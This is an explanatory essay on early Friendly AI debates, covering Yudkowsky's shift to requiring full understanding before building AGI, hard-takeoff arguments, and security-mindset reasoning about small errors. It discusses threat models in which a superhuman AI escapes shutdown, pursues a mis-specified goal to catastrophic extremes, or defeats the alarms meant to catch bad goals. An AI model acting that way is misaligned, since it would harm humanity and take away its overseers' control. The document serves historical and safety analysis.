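# Should unresolved "minor" problems in Friendly AI design block the work until they are fully understood?

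## What was Friendly AI, and what did its designers call a minor problem?

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence more capable than humans whose makers have designed its goals so that its actions are good for humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI theorist, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where he worked, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2001 and 2013, the subject was almost entirely theoretical. Nobody had a machine that needed such goals, and people interested in the question wrote papers, blog posts and long comment threads about what a design would have to contain.

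A complete design would have to solve many subproblems. Some looked small although nobody understood them, and the participants disagreed about whether to go ahead before solving them. One side held that such a problem might prove essential, so work should wait for a solution. The other side replied that waiting would let less careful projects determine the outcome and would keep researchers from learning by building things. Both sides had in mind a particular picture of how advanced AI would arrive.

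### Why the designers expected a single attempt

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including programming and AI research. It could therefore in principle improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from such an explosion.

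A hard takeoff is the fast version of the loop, in which ability rises too quickly to leave time for repair. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) estimated that an AI could go from roughly human intelligence, or less, to superintelligence in days or hours. His fullest argument for this, in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), starts from compound interest. An investor who keeps a constant sum in bonds and spends the returns gains at a steady rate (y = mt), while one who reinvests the returns gains exponentially (dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)). Human researchers improving technology with brains that stay much the same resemble the first investor, and an AI that rewrites the program doing the rewriting resembles the second. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI's progress should either peter out or run away. Growth at a pace humans could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly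 the right strength, which he called a "keyhole" and thought unlikely.

Readers objected to this immediately. One pointed out that m in the equation can take any value, that no boundary separates slow from fast, and that nobody had estimated m. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the course of a takeoff and still rule out a gentle one. The reply was that forecasting an asteroid's exact path differs from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but it settles the point only if the possible growth rates extend far beyond the human range. Yudkowsky supported that premise with analogies from evolution and computing hardware, but no measurements.

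Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, estimated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 serial operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He wrote that his argument would hold even if takeoff took two years. Robin Hanson, an economist and his main opponent on the subject, answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

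The expectation of a single attempt also came partly from engineering habit. When planning a toll bridge, an accountant assumes half the expected traffic, because the danger is too little revenue, while an engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI designers to reason like the engineer. They should assume that the AI improves itself in weeks or hours, that it soon commands advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody can shut down a first version that goes wrong. He therefore required "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first version to reach superhuman ability. This allows any number of errors that somebody, or the AI itself, can still correct. He also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely scenario, as well as the prudent one to plan for.

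By 2008 Yudkowsky had another reason to fear early mistakes. In the default case he described, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that changes itself haphazardly, and its values drift. He expected those values, including any errors in them, to freeze permanently once the AI became clever enough to guarantee that later changes would preserve its goals.

### What the designers set out to specify

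*Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length document that the Institute published in June 2001, was about architecture. Yudkowsky divided the task into three layers: an AI that makes a given decision correctly (content), an AI that can learn what correct decisions are (acquisition), and an AI that wants to learn this (structure). He considered only the last unique to Friendly AI. He also ruled out any solution that relied on the AI being dim or believing something false, since that would fail as its abilities grew. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was about the AI's goal. It proposed that the first version of the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and should act where those wishes agree. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this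 sense Fred wants box B. The theory was changing quickly. In the introduction, Yudkowsky joked that the text would stay current until his next unexpected insight, due in late June, but he later added that the insight had come after two days.

Much of the discussion took place outside such papers. In the early years it ran on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman intelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) cited messages to the list alongside the paper he was criticising, and credited both with removing some undefined terms from the Institute's earlier guidelines. The discussion later moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog to which Hanson and Yudkowsky both contributed and which drew over a quarter of a million page views a month, according to a comment from late 2008. The two men debated hard takeoff there at length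 in the last weeks of that year, and afterwards collected their posts as a book. Yudkowsky's posts then went to LessWrong, a community site where the old comment threads stayed open, so a single thread may contain objections written years apart.

Five subproblems of the period give an idea of the range:

- How can an AI rewrite its own code many times over and keep the goals it began with?
- What should it value, given that people disagree and often do not know what they want?
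- Which decision theory, meaning which rule for choosing among actions, should it follow when other agents can predict its choice?
- How should it treat a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss, when a stranger's absurd threat could outweigh every ordinary consideration if the stakes he names are large enough?
- How can it model the people around it without producing, as the LessWrong Wiki describes the risk, conscious beings inside its own model of the world?

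The list mixes engineering with questions that philosophers had argued about for decades, and a reader could easily take the last two for curiosities. The 2004 paper contains a different kind of ranking, by difficulty. Yudkowsky called the first problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", placed choosing something nice to do with the AI in the middle, and called designing a framework of goals that does not automatically wipe out the human species "the hard part". An easy problem can still be fatal if left unsolved, and Yudkowsky warned in the same paper that to win one must win at every critical stage.

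### Three meanings of "minor"

A minor problem here means a subproblem that someone judges unimportant to the outcome, whether or not anyone understands it. They may think that the harm would be small, that the problem will probably never arise, or that somebody can easily fix it later. The 2001 glossary already contains all three considerations. Yudkowsky complained there that people raised one kind of failure, in which an AI obeys the letter of an order but misses its spirit, far too often "given its relative severity and probability". He also noted that an error in an otherwise Friendly AI may or may not be recoverable.

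"Minor" most naturally means small in effect, but this is also its most ambiguous meaning, because it depends on what the effect is compared with. Yudkowsky used an example from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where software citizens live under a rule that nobody may intervene in another's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad may then spend tens of thousands of subjective years in pain, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky counted questions like this among the "fine detail" of Friendliness, which is reasonable when the comparison is human extinction, but hardly so from the citizen's point of view.

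Yudkowsky argued that even an unlikely problem can deserve attention if enough lives are at stake. An AI that controls traffic could endanger a few million people, while a superhuman AI with nanotechnology could endanger billions. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second deserves as much attention as the certainty of the first. He did not hold himself to that arithmetic, but he thought the stakes should help decide which scenarios to prepare for.

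Of the possible meanings of "minor", the 2001 design relied most on "easy to fix later". If the AI can learn what is right and wants to, then mistakes in its initial beliefs about right and wrong are, in Yudkowsky's words, "small risks". In the next sentence, he called any specific mistake unacceptable, no matter how small. The two statements are consistent because the first is about the whole design and the second is about the programmer's duty. A designer may assume that mistakes will happen and build something that corrects them, but should not leave a known mistake in place.

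The three meanings can be combined by multiplication. Let p be the probability that an unresolved problem causes trouble, h the harm if it does and nobody repairs it, and r the chance that somebody repairs it in time. The expected harm is p × h × (1 − r). Suppose a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing trouble and would, if nobody repaired it, kill six billion people, roughly the world population when Yudkowsky wrote. The expected loss is 60,000 lives if the chance of repair is 99%, and six million if it is zero. These numbers are only illustrative. The designers assumed a hard takeoff, which lowers r towards zero unless the AI corrects itself, and superhuman power, which raises h towards the loss of everything. Someone who accepts both assumptions and still calls a problem minor must rely almost entirely on a low p, or on evidence that this particular problem could do only limited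 damage.

### What a problem can block

In modern software practice, a "blocker" is a problem that a team must resolve before work can continue. The early writers spoke of stopping, or of not being ready. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his own change of mind, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that AGI researchers lost standing if they said "I'm not ready to write code", because colleagues and the public recognised only people who knew how to build an AGI and people who worked on something narrower because they did not. He placed himself between the two, since he intended to build an AGI but knew that he could not yet do so safely, and was still trying to complete his map of Friendly AI.

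"Stop" can mean two different things. A launch blocker prohibits running or releasing the system but allows research and even programming to continue. A research blocker prohibits any building or coding until someone resolves the problem. Both allow people to think about the problem, which is the only way to solve it.

The comments under the essay show how easily the two are confused. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, read Yudkowsky as demanding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before anyone built a powerful AGI. He objected that people who work without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Another commenter replied that if the plan is to switch on an AGI only when one knows it to be Friendly, leaving out the Friendliness does not get anyone there faster. The same commenter accepted that technical thinking about AGI might teach something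 useful, but allowed it only as study, not as a real attempt to build one. The commenter therefore defended a launch blocker on principle and added a looser research blocker for safety. Someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second.

If a problem blocks the work, there also has to be a condition for resuming it, and "until we fully understand the problem" is vague. It might mean a proof. Yudkowsky wanted guarantees strong enough to survive a billion successive self-modifications, and he did not trust testing to provide them because small risks accumulate. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would survive all of them only about 37% of the time. But he had also pointed out that proving an AI will keep its goal does not make the goal safe. His list of ways to wipe out the human species included an AI that preserves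 its goal with near certainty through every improvement, built by people who do not understand what that goal will make it do.

Understanding may also mean being able to explain why the system behaves well, and therefore where it might stop doing so. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, used an old story, which he conceded may be apocryphal, about a neural network that sorted photographs of tanks correctly in testing but for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Colin Allen, replying in the same volume, agreed that designers should not assume a system will work outside the conditions of its tests, but found this warning about as practical as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He wrote that real engineers start from designs they have inherited and go through cycles of testing and refinement.

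On the most demanding reading, "fully understood" means that nothing about the problem can surprise anyone. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought this was unattainable. He wrote that the future always has one surprise that nobody anticipated, and his list of prudent assumptions included that programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. He therefore advised designers to "oversolve" the problem and leave a wide margin of safety, which is different from requiring them to understand everything before they begin.

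## Where did the demand for full understanding come from?

When Yudkowsky advised designers to "oversolve" Friendly AI in 2001, he still expected the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. He later adopted a stricter rule and explained why in three September 2008 posts, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In the first two, he writes about his younger selves in the third person and labels them by year, as in "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". His surviving mailing-list messages from the period support the outline of his story but contradict parts of it.

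### The plan before the doubt

Yudkowsky (1996) announced some new web pages in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* and offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it surpassed human intelligence. He set the target at 2010 and would have preferred 2005, because he wanted the AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons that could destroy humanity. The core of the program would be open source, like Linux, so that volunteers could share the labour.

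He saw no need to design the AI's goals, because he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another post in the 2008 series, he called this a "mysterious view of morality". His argument, which he considered formal, was that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring that case. If life does have a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. Building one is therefore the right thing to do if anything is.

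By 2008 he thought the mistake was to equate what is right with an argument that would compel any mind. Without that assumption, a machine could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no motive to act on it.

### A doubt about the case he had set aside

In 2000 it occurred to him that people might want an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". His premises gave him a quick answer, which was that if life is meaningless then nothing is right, not even respecting people's preferences. He later called this "the obvious dodge".

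He kept thinking because he saw a political difficulty. People who preferred to stay alive even if the universe was meaningless would have reason to oppose his project and support one that took their wishes into account. This conflict would begin at once and obstruct the work even if life turned out to have a meaning. That bothered him a good deal, because he had believed his argument removed every legitimate conflict over who should build the first superintelligence, and he found the idea of fighting over it unbearably stupid.

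The doubt therefore concerned a gap in an argument, in a case he thought unlikely. The harm he had in mind was discord among humans, not the AI killing everyone.

Yudkowsky listed the excuses that could have ended the matter, most of which he had since heard from other people. "The problem is too hard to solve" came from would-be AGI builders who thought they were clever enough to create a mind but not to make it Friendly. Others told him that worrying about the possibility would be "a poor use of resources" when humanity might wipe itself out first, and that "you've got to go with what you have". He also listed "The world doesn't have the time" and "It's unsolvable".

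Yudkowsky's reasons for continuing were mostly personal. He was a perfectionist, and he wanted to fix the flaw in a theory that had seemed airtight. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who had funded the start of the Institute and would presumably prefer not to die whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should get what he thinks he is paying for. He could have kept quiet about the problem, but he tried to live as though the whole world might hear his thoughts at any moment, and he reminded himself that somebody might soon invent a reliable lie detector.

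By 2008 Yudkowsky thought none of these motives mattered. "Actions screen off justifications", he wrote, meaning that once you know what someone did, their reasons tell you nothing more about the result. He got better at the subject because he worked on the details, whereas someone with a good argument for not working on them would have learned nothing. But he also wrote in the post that he did not know, when he started, that the problem would be especially difficult or slow. This fits the lesson less comfortably, because the excuse about lack of time might have tempted him more if he had known.

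### The patch

Yudkowsky's solution was a fallback morality, a set of goals for the AI to follow if it looked for a purpose in the universe and found none. He described it in 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, called his instructions to the AI "suggestions" that would give humanity a good outcome by default if the AI failed to discover other motives. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, argued that the AI would discard the suggestions if there is an objective morality. If there is none, he thought the AI should keep them, because noticing that a goal has no ultimate justification is not a reason to drop it when nothing better is available.

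This was a change from Yudkowsky's earlier position that the AI needed no initial goals, and at least one reader noticed it at the time. In the same discussion, list member xgl (2000) corrected his own summary of Yudkowsky's design to say that the AI would act because something was objectively right, "_or_ because it had nothing better to do".

The grounds for trusting the patch were thin, because they relied on an inference from one person's introspection to a machine that nobody had designed. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, wrote that his confidence came mainly from the match between his own goals and those he wanted to build. He had moved from having no goals except provisional ones to having goals for both cases, and his mind had not slid back. He took this as some evidence that the AI's mind would not either.

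Awkwardly, the patch also left his strategy unchanged. With instructions for both cases, building an AI quickly looked correct whether or not life had a meaning. In the message of March 2000, he called for developing a "Sysop" as fast as possible and deploying it immediately. This AI would run the world rather like an operating system and prevent its inhabitants from harming one another. He pointed out that 150,000 people died every day it was delayed.

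*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is mainly about this failure to change course. Yudkowsky thought the contingency plan had helped him somewhat by letting him question his view of morality without feeling that the world would end if it were wrong. He could admit a 10% chance of error, then 20%. But he never had one large shock that might have made him change everything else. He thought he should have declared "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire", his name for abandoning every belief that rests on a broken assumption and starting again. Instead he went back over his old arguments against banning new technologies. He did not say "I don't know how to do this", or that the project was "not yet ready to start coding".

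A 10% chance was already too high for a side issue. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of finding no morality to obey, in which case the lives of six billion people depend on its default goals. If those goals are certain to fail, the expected loss is 600 million lives. If they have a 10% chance of failing, it is 60 million. Yudkowsky had classed the problem as minor because the case seemed improbable, but the potential harm was so large that nearly everything depended on the quality of the patch. Yet on 26 March 2000, when he returned to the *Otter* thread, he said he did not know that he could sit down and write a goal system that was not fragile. He expected to understand what to put in it once the architecture of a less-than-human AI existed. By September he believed he could write a complete set of instructions "RIGHT NOW", with "some dangerous shortcuts", though he added that he was still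 thinking it through.

A new way of thinking about intelligence, as an optimisation process, finally showed that the patch was inadequate. An optimisation process steers events towards particular outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. Natural selection does this without understanding anything. If an AI is a powerful process of the same general kind, it has no built-in tendency to look for the right thing to do, and it will pursue whatever target its design gives it. Yudkowsky had considered it the normal case that the machine would discover morality for itself, and he had designed the fallback as insurance. Without that normal case, the whole plan depended on the fallback.

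### The rule of late 2002

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the reversal to late 2002, when Yudkowsky asked what his 1997 proposals would have done, "insofar as they were coherent enough" to have done anything. He concluded that they would have killed everyone. He avoided telling himself "I almost destroyed the world!" because that would have flattered him, but he also didn't excuse himself for having no code to run, since he had fully intended to write it.

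He decided that he had to stop, and that in his earlier ignorance only one policy could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." The comparison is to a minefield, where people can find many clever arguments for stepping on a patch of ground, but the arguments don't change whether there is a mine under it.

The rule shifts the burden of proof, so that not knowing of a fatal flaw is no reason to go ahead. Other AGI researchers had defended their plans to him by saying that they did not know the plans could not work, which he compared to asking how he could be sure they would not win the lottery. He also argued that a person who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for not knowing them. When he was younger, he had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued that the risk was tolerable, but he had estimated it with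 the same faulty understanding that produced the mistake.

He also stopped measuring himself against rivals. "I was not being graded on a curve", he wrote, meaning that even the best available project could still be fatal. This standard requires a project to be good enough, but it does not answer Shane Legg's objection in the comments that a project might follow the rule faithfully and finish too late.

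As first stated, the rule does not mention minor problems, and it requires knowing that the ground is safe rather than understanding everything. A stricter version appears in Yudkowsky (2004), *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message sent to the SL4 list on 29 December 2004. He wrote that Friendly AI "had to be done deliberately rather than by accident", which he took to mean using only algorithms where he understood why they worked, fitting everything into a complete theoretical framework, and avoiding self-modification that succeeds only with some probability. Under those conditions, a small unexplained component is enough to hold up the design, however unimportant it seems. He missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem".

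### The cost of saying "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky thought he had not stopped earlier partly because admitting he was not ready to write code meant losing status. An audience might give some credit to a person who claimed to be ready and lacked only funding, but after such an admission status "drops like a depleted uranium balloon". Six billion other people also did not know how to build an AGI, so the admission seemed to leave a researcher with nothing to distinguish him from them. Yudkowsky challenged readers to name anyone else who openly held his middle position.

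He blamed himself as well as his audience. He had absorbed the same attitude and disliked being unable to call himself ready. He may also have flinched from slowing down what he saw as progress towards the Singularity. Above all, he had not believed "on a gut level" that a mistake could kill him. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had thought of humanity's future as indestructible. He suspected something similar in AGI researchers who warned that a careful project would lose the race, and thought they could vividly imagine losing to a competitor or running out of venture capital, but not causing the deaths of six billion people.

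The comments under the post partly support his complaint. The first jokingly began "Yadda yadda yadda, show us the code". A later, much angrier commenter compared him to someone planning to spend a lifetime thinking about the Great American Novel before writing it, and remarked that someone who never produces anything testable is safe from public failure. This is a fair point about incentives. If a field penalises people for admitting ignorance, too many will claim to be ready, but a researcher who is excused from building anything also avoids one of the usual ways of finding out that he is wrong.

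A comment signed "Ben G", evidently from Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCogPrime AGI project, disputed the claim that the middle position did not exist. He said that trying to understand a problem before writing code was called theoretical AI research, and that a good part of the academic field did it. He accepted that Yudkowsky's motives were unusual. His claim and the one he disputed are partly compatible, because a theorist can have a respectable career without ever promising to build an AGI, while Yudkowsky's difficulty came from promising one and then announcing that he would wait.

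### What he wrote at the time

The messages from 2000 confirm that Yudkowsky began with the working assumption that morality is objective, added default goals in case it isn't, and still wanted to build AI quickly. The message from 2004 confirms that he later held a much stricter standard and considered his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. In other respects, the later account oversimplifies what happened.

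In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had assumed progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", and had only just given up that assumption in 2001. But in March 2000 he had agreed with his opponent on the list, den Otter, that an AI's motives were "a coinflip" and that AIs "might wipe us out". Two weeks later he accepted a range of 10% to 70% for the chance of success and said he cared only that it was the best chance his actions could affect. He had also considered giving programmers an override, but rejected it because he thought planning for one would cause social anxiety, which would do more harm than leaving out the override. This is consistent with the 2008 posts, in which he distinguished between acknowledging a danger and feeling it, though no archive can test that distinction. On paper, at least, he knew about the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway,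 so lack of awareness cannot have been the whole problem.

Yudkowsky also seems to have admitted error earlier than he remembered. His later post *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes Eliezer2001 as "never saying outright, 'I was wrong before.'" But in November 2000, in *Re: AI safeguards* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he told the Extropians that he "used to be somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI because he had taken objective morality as the default, and that he had "since gotten over this". This admission covers his attitude to the problem but not his strategy, so it only qualifies the later account.

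His explanation for abandoning open-source development has a similar weakness. In 2008 he presented the change as the one concession his younger self made after realising that AI could be dangerous. But in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute opened in July 2000, he attributed this and other changes to a better understanding of seed AI, which had suggested that a small private team might manage the job. If it proved harder than expected, he wrote, the old strategies "would still be a valid fallback plan".

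The date of the final reversal is also a little uncertain. The LessWrong page for the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, edited by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the "final catastrophic enlightenment" to 2003 rather than late 2002. A commenter on the 2008 post quoted a statement from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody would fund it properly and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after the change. The statement does at least show that he was reconsidering other routes, although the appeal to Moore's Law belongs to his older way of thinking.

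Yudkowsky's conduct is better evidence than his memory that he took the rule seriously, even when it held up his own work. When a reader asked in 2008 how much his past failures had affected his confidence, he replied that confidence and doubt were both easy to profess, and pointed to what he had done. He said the failures had "prevented me from writing code as yet" and had led him to spend much of his time on better theories. His conduct cannot show that the rule was right, because nobody built the 1997 design, and the judgement that it would have been fatal depends on the theory he adopted afterwards.

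The episode is also a single case, which Yudkowsky recalled about six years after the turning point and wrote up to persuade other researchers not to dismiss Friendly AI. *My Naturalistic Awakening* warns that "Memory fades". He chose this doubt for the story because it had turned out to matter. The three posts do not give the number of other small doubts he pursued in those years that led nowhere, and a reader would need that number to judge how often a small doubt deserves such treatment.

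## Why might a problem that looks minor turn out to be essential?

That one small doubt led Yudkowsky to reverse his strategy does not show that small doubts generally deserve so much attention. A general rule needs a general argument, and he never wrote his out in one place. Its parts appear in blog posts from 2008 and 2009 and in two dialogues about computer security from 2017. If "essential" describes a problem that ruins the outcome when nobody solves it, even if the rest of the design is right, the argument has five premises:

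1. Nobody can judge how important a problem is without understanding something about it.
2. A Friendly AI design can fail through any one essential part.
3. A capable optimiser finds small errors and enlarges them.
4. Nobody can undo the failure.
5. Confusion about one part of the design is a sign of confusion about other parts.

The conclusion is that any unexplained problem, however small it looks, should hold up the work. This could mean investigating the problem, not launching the AI, or not building it at all. Each of these needs more support than the one before.

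### Rating what nobody understands

Yudkowsky summarized the opening premise in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* by writing that people who do not know the rules "cannot model the penalty of ignorance". In *Nonperson Predicates*, a post from late 2008, he applied this to an AI whose models of the people around it might be conscious. The AI would kill a conscious being whenever it discarded such a model for predicting badly.

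Yudkowsky imagined a designer dismissing the possibility that an AI's models are conscious as one of the "relatively minor problems" that matter less than finishing quickly. But the designer does not know whether a mind much simpler than a human one can be conscious, how early an AI could produce one, or how many models it would try. There is no problem if none of the models is conscious, but if most are and the AI tries trillions, the death toll would exceed that of every war in history. Yudkowsky advised widening one's confidence intervals when confused.

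Taken strictly, the premise is too strong, because people can often limit the damage from something they do not understand. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue, an investor asks a security expert about a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods by themselves. The expert would worry less about unknown bugs if the drones carried little cash, the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and staff checked paper receipts daily. The company could take these precautions without knowing what the bugs are. Someone must still understand either the problem or the safeguards that contain it, and the designers did not believe they had reliable safeguards for a superhuman AI.

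### One missing part

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that designers could leave out one thing that humans value, get everything else right, and still produce a dull or empty future. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) names three such things: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. An AI without any notion of boredom might identify the single best experience available and give people that one over and over, which is why boredom is on the list even though it seems an odd choice.

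Critics doubted that the outcomes divide so neatly into success and failure. One commenter on the 2008 post expected a range of more and less desirable results, and added that most arrangements of a 747's parts don't fly, but that this matters little when planning a flight. The reply was that a 747 in flight can still fail fatally at any number of points. Both are right about aeroplanes, which engineers understand well enough to know that a broken fuel line can cause a crash but a broken reading lamp cannot. The premise is plausible if it means that some parts of a Friendly AI are as critical as a fuel line, but it does not follow that any particular unsolved problem involves one of those parts.

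A sceptic on the LessWrong page *What is human morals and metamorals?* raises a different challenge, asking whether the universe was "terribly lucky" to have produced human-like values rather than others. If many sets of values would lead to a good future, losing one of ours matters less. A commenter answered that any intelligent species will approve of the values it happens to have. That explains why humans would mind the loss, but not how much would be lost from any other point of view.

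### Twenty small risks

Suppose a design has 20 open problems, each with an independent 3% chance of being essential. The chance that at least one is essential is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. With five problems, it is about 14%. Someone who considers the problems one at a time could reasonably call each one unlikely to matter, and still accept nearly even odds of disaster by ignoring all 20.

If either all of the problems are essential or none are, the chance that at least one is essential stays at 3% however many there are. With 20 problems, the expected number of essential ones is 0.6 (20 × 0.03), the same as if they were independent. If at most one of the 20 can be essential, the individual chances add up to a 60% chance that one is.

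The premises support treating the problems as partly linked. Problems as different as choosing an AI's values and preserving them through self-modification could go wrong for unrelated reasons. But the same people would be designing both parts, and if they are confused in general, they have probably underrated many problems. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that the designers are badly confused, and that each problem has an 11% chance of being essential if they are and a 1% chance if they aren't. The average is still 3%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 problems is essential is about 33%.

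| How the problems are related | 5 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 3% | 3% |
| Partly linked by the designers' confusion | 13% | 33% |
| Independent | 14% | 46% |
| No more than one can be essential | 15% | 60% |

The 3% is invented, and changing it affects the total more than changing the links does. With 20 independent problems, a rating of 0.1% each gives a total of 2%, while 10% each gives 88%, so the calculation cannot show that the danger is large. It does show that a long list of unexplained problems needs much lower individual ratings than a short one before anyone can safely ignore it. People who do not understand the problems are poorly placed to give ratings that low.

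The same arithmetic weakens the case for stopping everything over one small problem. Solving one of the 20 independent problems only lowers the total risk from 46% to 44%.

### What a search will find

Yudkowsky's later work on computer security gives the fullest defence of the claim that an optimiser enlarges small errors. MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. If 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs per second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might still find one. Yudkowsky added that the search for particular outcomes matters more than the presence of an enemy.

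The term "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who recommended in *The Security Mindset* (2008) asking how one might evade a security device, or obey the letter of a law while getting around its spirit. In the Princeton CITP blog post *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, the computer scientist Ed Felten extended the idea to faults that seem harmless. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Felten acknowledged that not every harmless failure leads to serious trouble, but he was surprised by how often a clever adversary could combine several into something dangerous.

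A commenter under Felten's post described how a search can make an unlikely failure much more likely. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string, which has about a 1 in 2^192 chance of also occurring inside the attachment. But if the program builds the string from the computer's identity and the time of day, someone who knows both can deliberately put the same string in a file, and the chance may rise to 1 in 100.

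The comparison with Friendly AI is imperfect, because an attacker is trying to break the system, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal is only pursuing that goal. But the AI may still do harm without hostile intentions. A commenter on the 2008 post imagined a numerical overflow raising the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50. The AI would then look for the plan that produces the most cheesecake, and the better it is at searching, the less of everything else would be left.

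The premise therefore holds for errors in whatever the AI maximises and in any restraint that keeps it from a higher score, but not for every defect in the program. A wrong date in a log file remains a minor error unless some part of the search depends on it. The 2017 dialogues apply the premise more widely, to everything an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with, which could be most of a tightly connected program.

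### No second attempt

One reader of the drone dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, asked whether lax security might be reasonable. Banks lose some money to fraud every year and reimburse their customers, and they prefer this to buying everything the experts recommend. Another reader replied that small security holes might unexpectedly grow. But the expert in the dialogue agrees with the banks on the main point, saying that if software destroys nothing important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of limited resources.

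The argument therefore depends heavily on the failure being permanent. If the failure could be reversed, a hidden essential problem would be a reason to keep money and time in reserve. The case for permanence is only as strong as the designers' case for a hard takeoff. Commenters in 2008 proposed simpler remedies, such as rolling the AI back to an earlier state, cutting its power, or blowing it up. These would work if somebody noticed the fault while people still controlled the machine, but a hard takeoff leaves no such time.

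A mistake can become permanent only once people switch on an AI that could escape their control. Before then, they can throw away a written design or delete a program that is too limited to improve itself. The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore a much stronger reason to block launch over an unresolved problem than to block research.

### Confusion in one place

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky wrote that a question seems impossible because the thinker is confused, not because the subject is magical. He suspected, based on his experience with similar problems, that nobody could be good enough to build a Friendly AI while still confused about consciousness. That is weak evidence. People often do excellent technical work while holding muddled views about free will, and he did not explain why building an AI would be different.

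The 2017 dialogue offers a better version. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has found a way to steal data with it. Nothing in the program was supposed to cause a crash, so a crash proves that the programmers misunderstand some part of their code, and they cannot know how far the misunderstanding extends.

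A contradiction is much better evidence of wider confusion than a known gap. A crash contradicts something the programmers believed, whereas they already know they lack a theory of consciousness. But if the designers had confidently assumed that a gap did not matter, discovering that it does is comparable evidence. In the partly linked case from the table, finding that one supposedly minor problem is essential raises the chance that the designers are badly confused from 20% to 73%, and the average chance that any other problem is essential from 3% to about 8%.

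A misunderstanding that causes a design flaw can also undermine the safeguards against it. In MIRI's dialogue, a programmer encrypts a password file and hides seven keys in seven places. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven is one in ten million. But someone who has obtained a couple of the keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly and will get the rest too, so the true chance could be close to 10%. Similarly, designers who have misunderstood the AI's goals may also have misunderstood the alarms they installed to detect bad goals.

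### Does the argument prove too much?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes the wager as an argument for believing in God, or at least taking steps to believe. In its familiar form, even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Phil, a commenter on the 2008 post, saw a similar "Yudkowsky wager", in which the destruction of the universe would be so bad that people must work on Friendly AI "whatever the probabilities are". He felt that Pascal's argument was invalid but found it hard to explain why.

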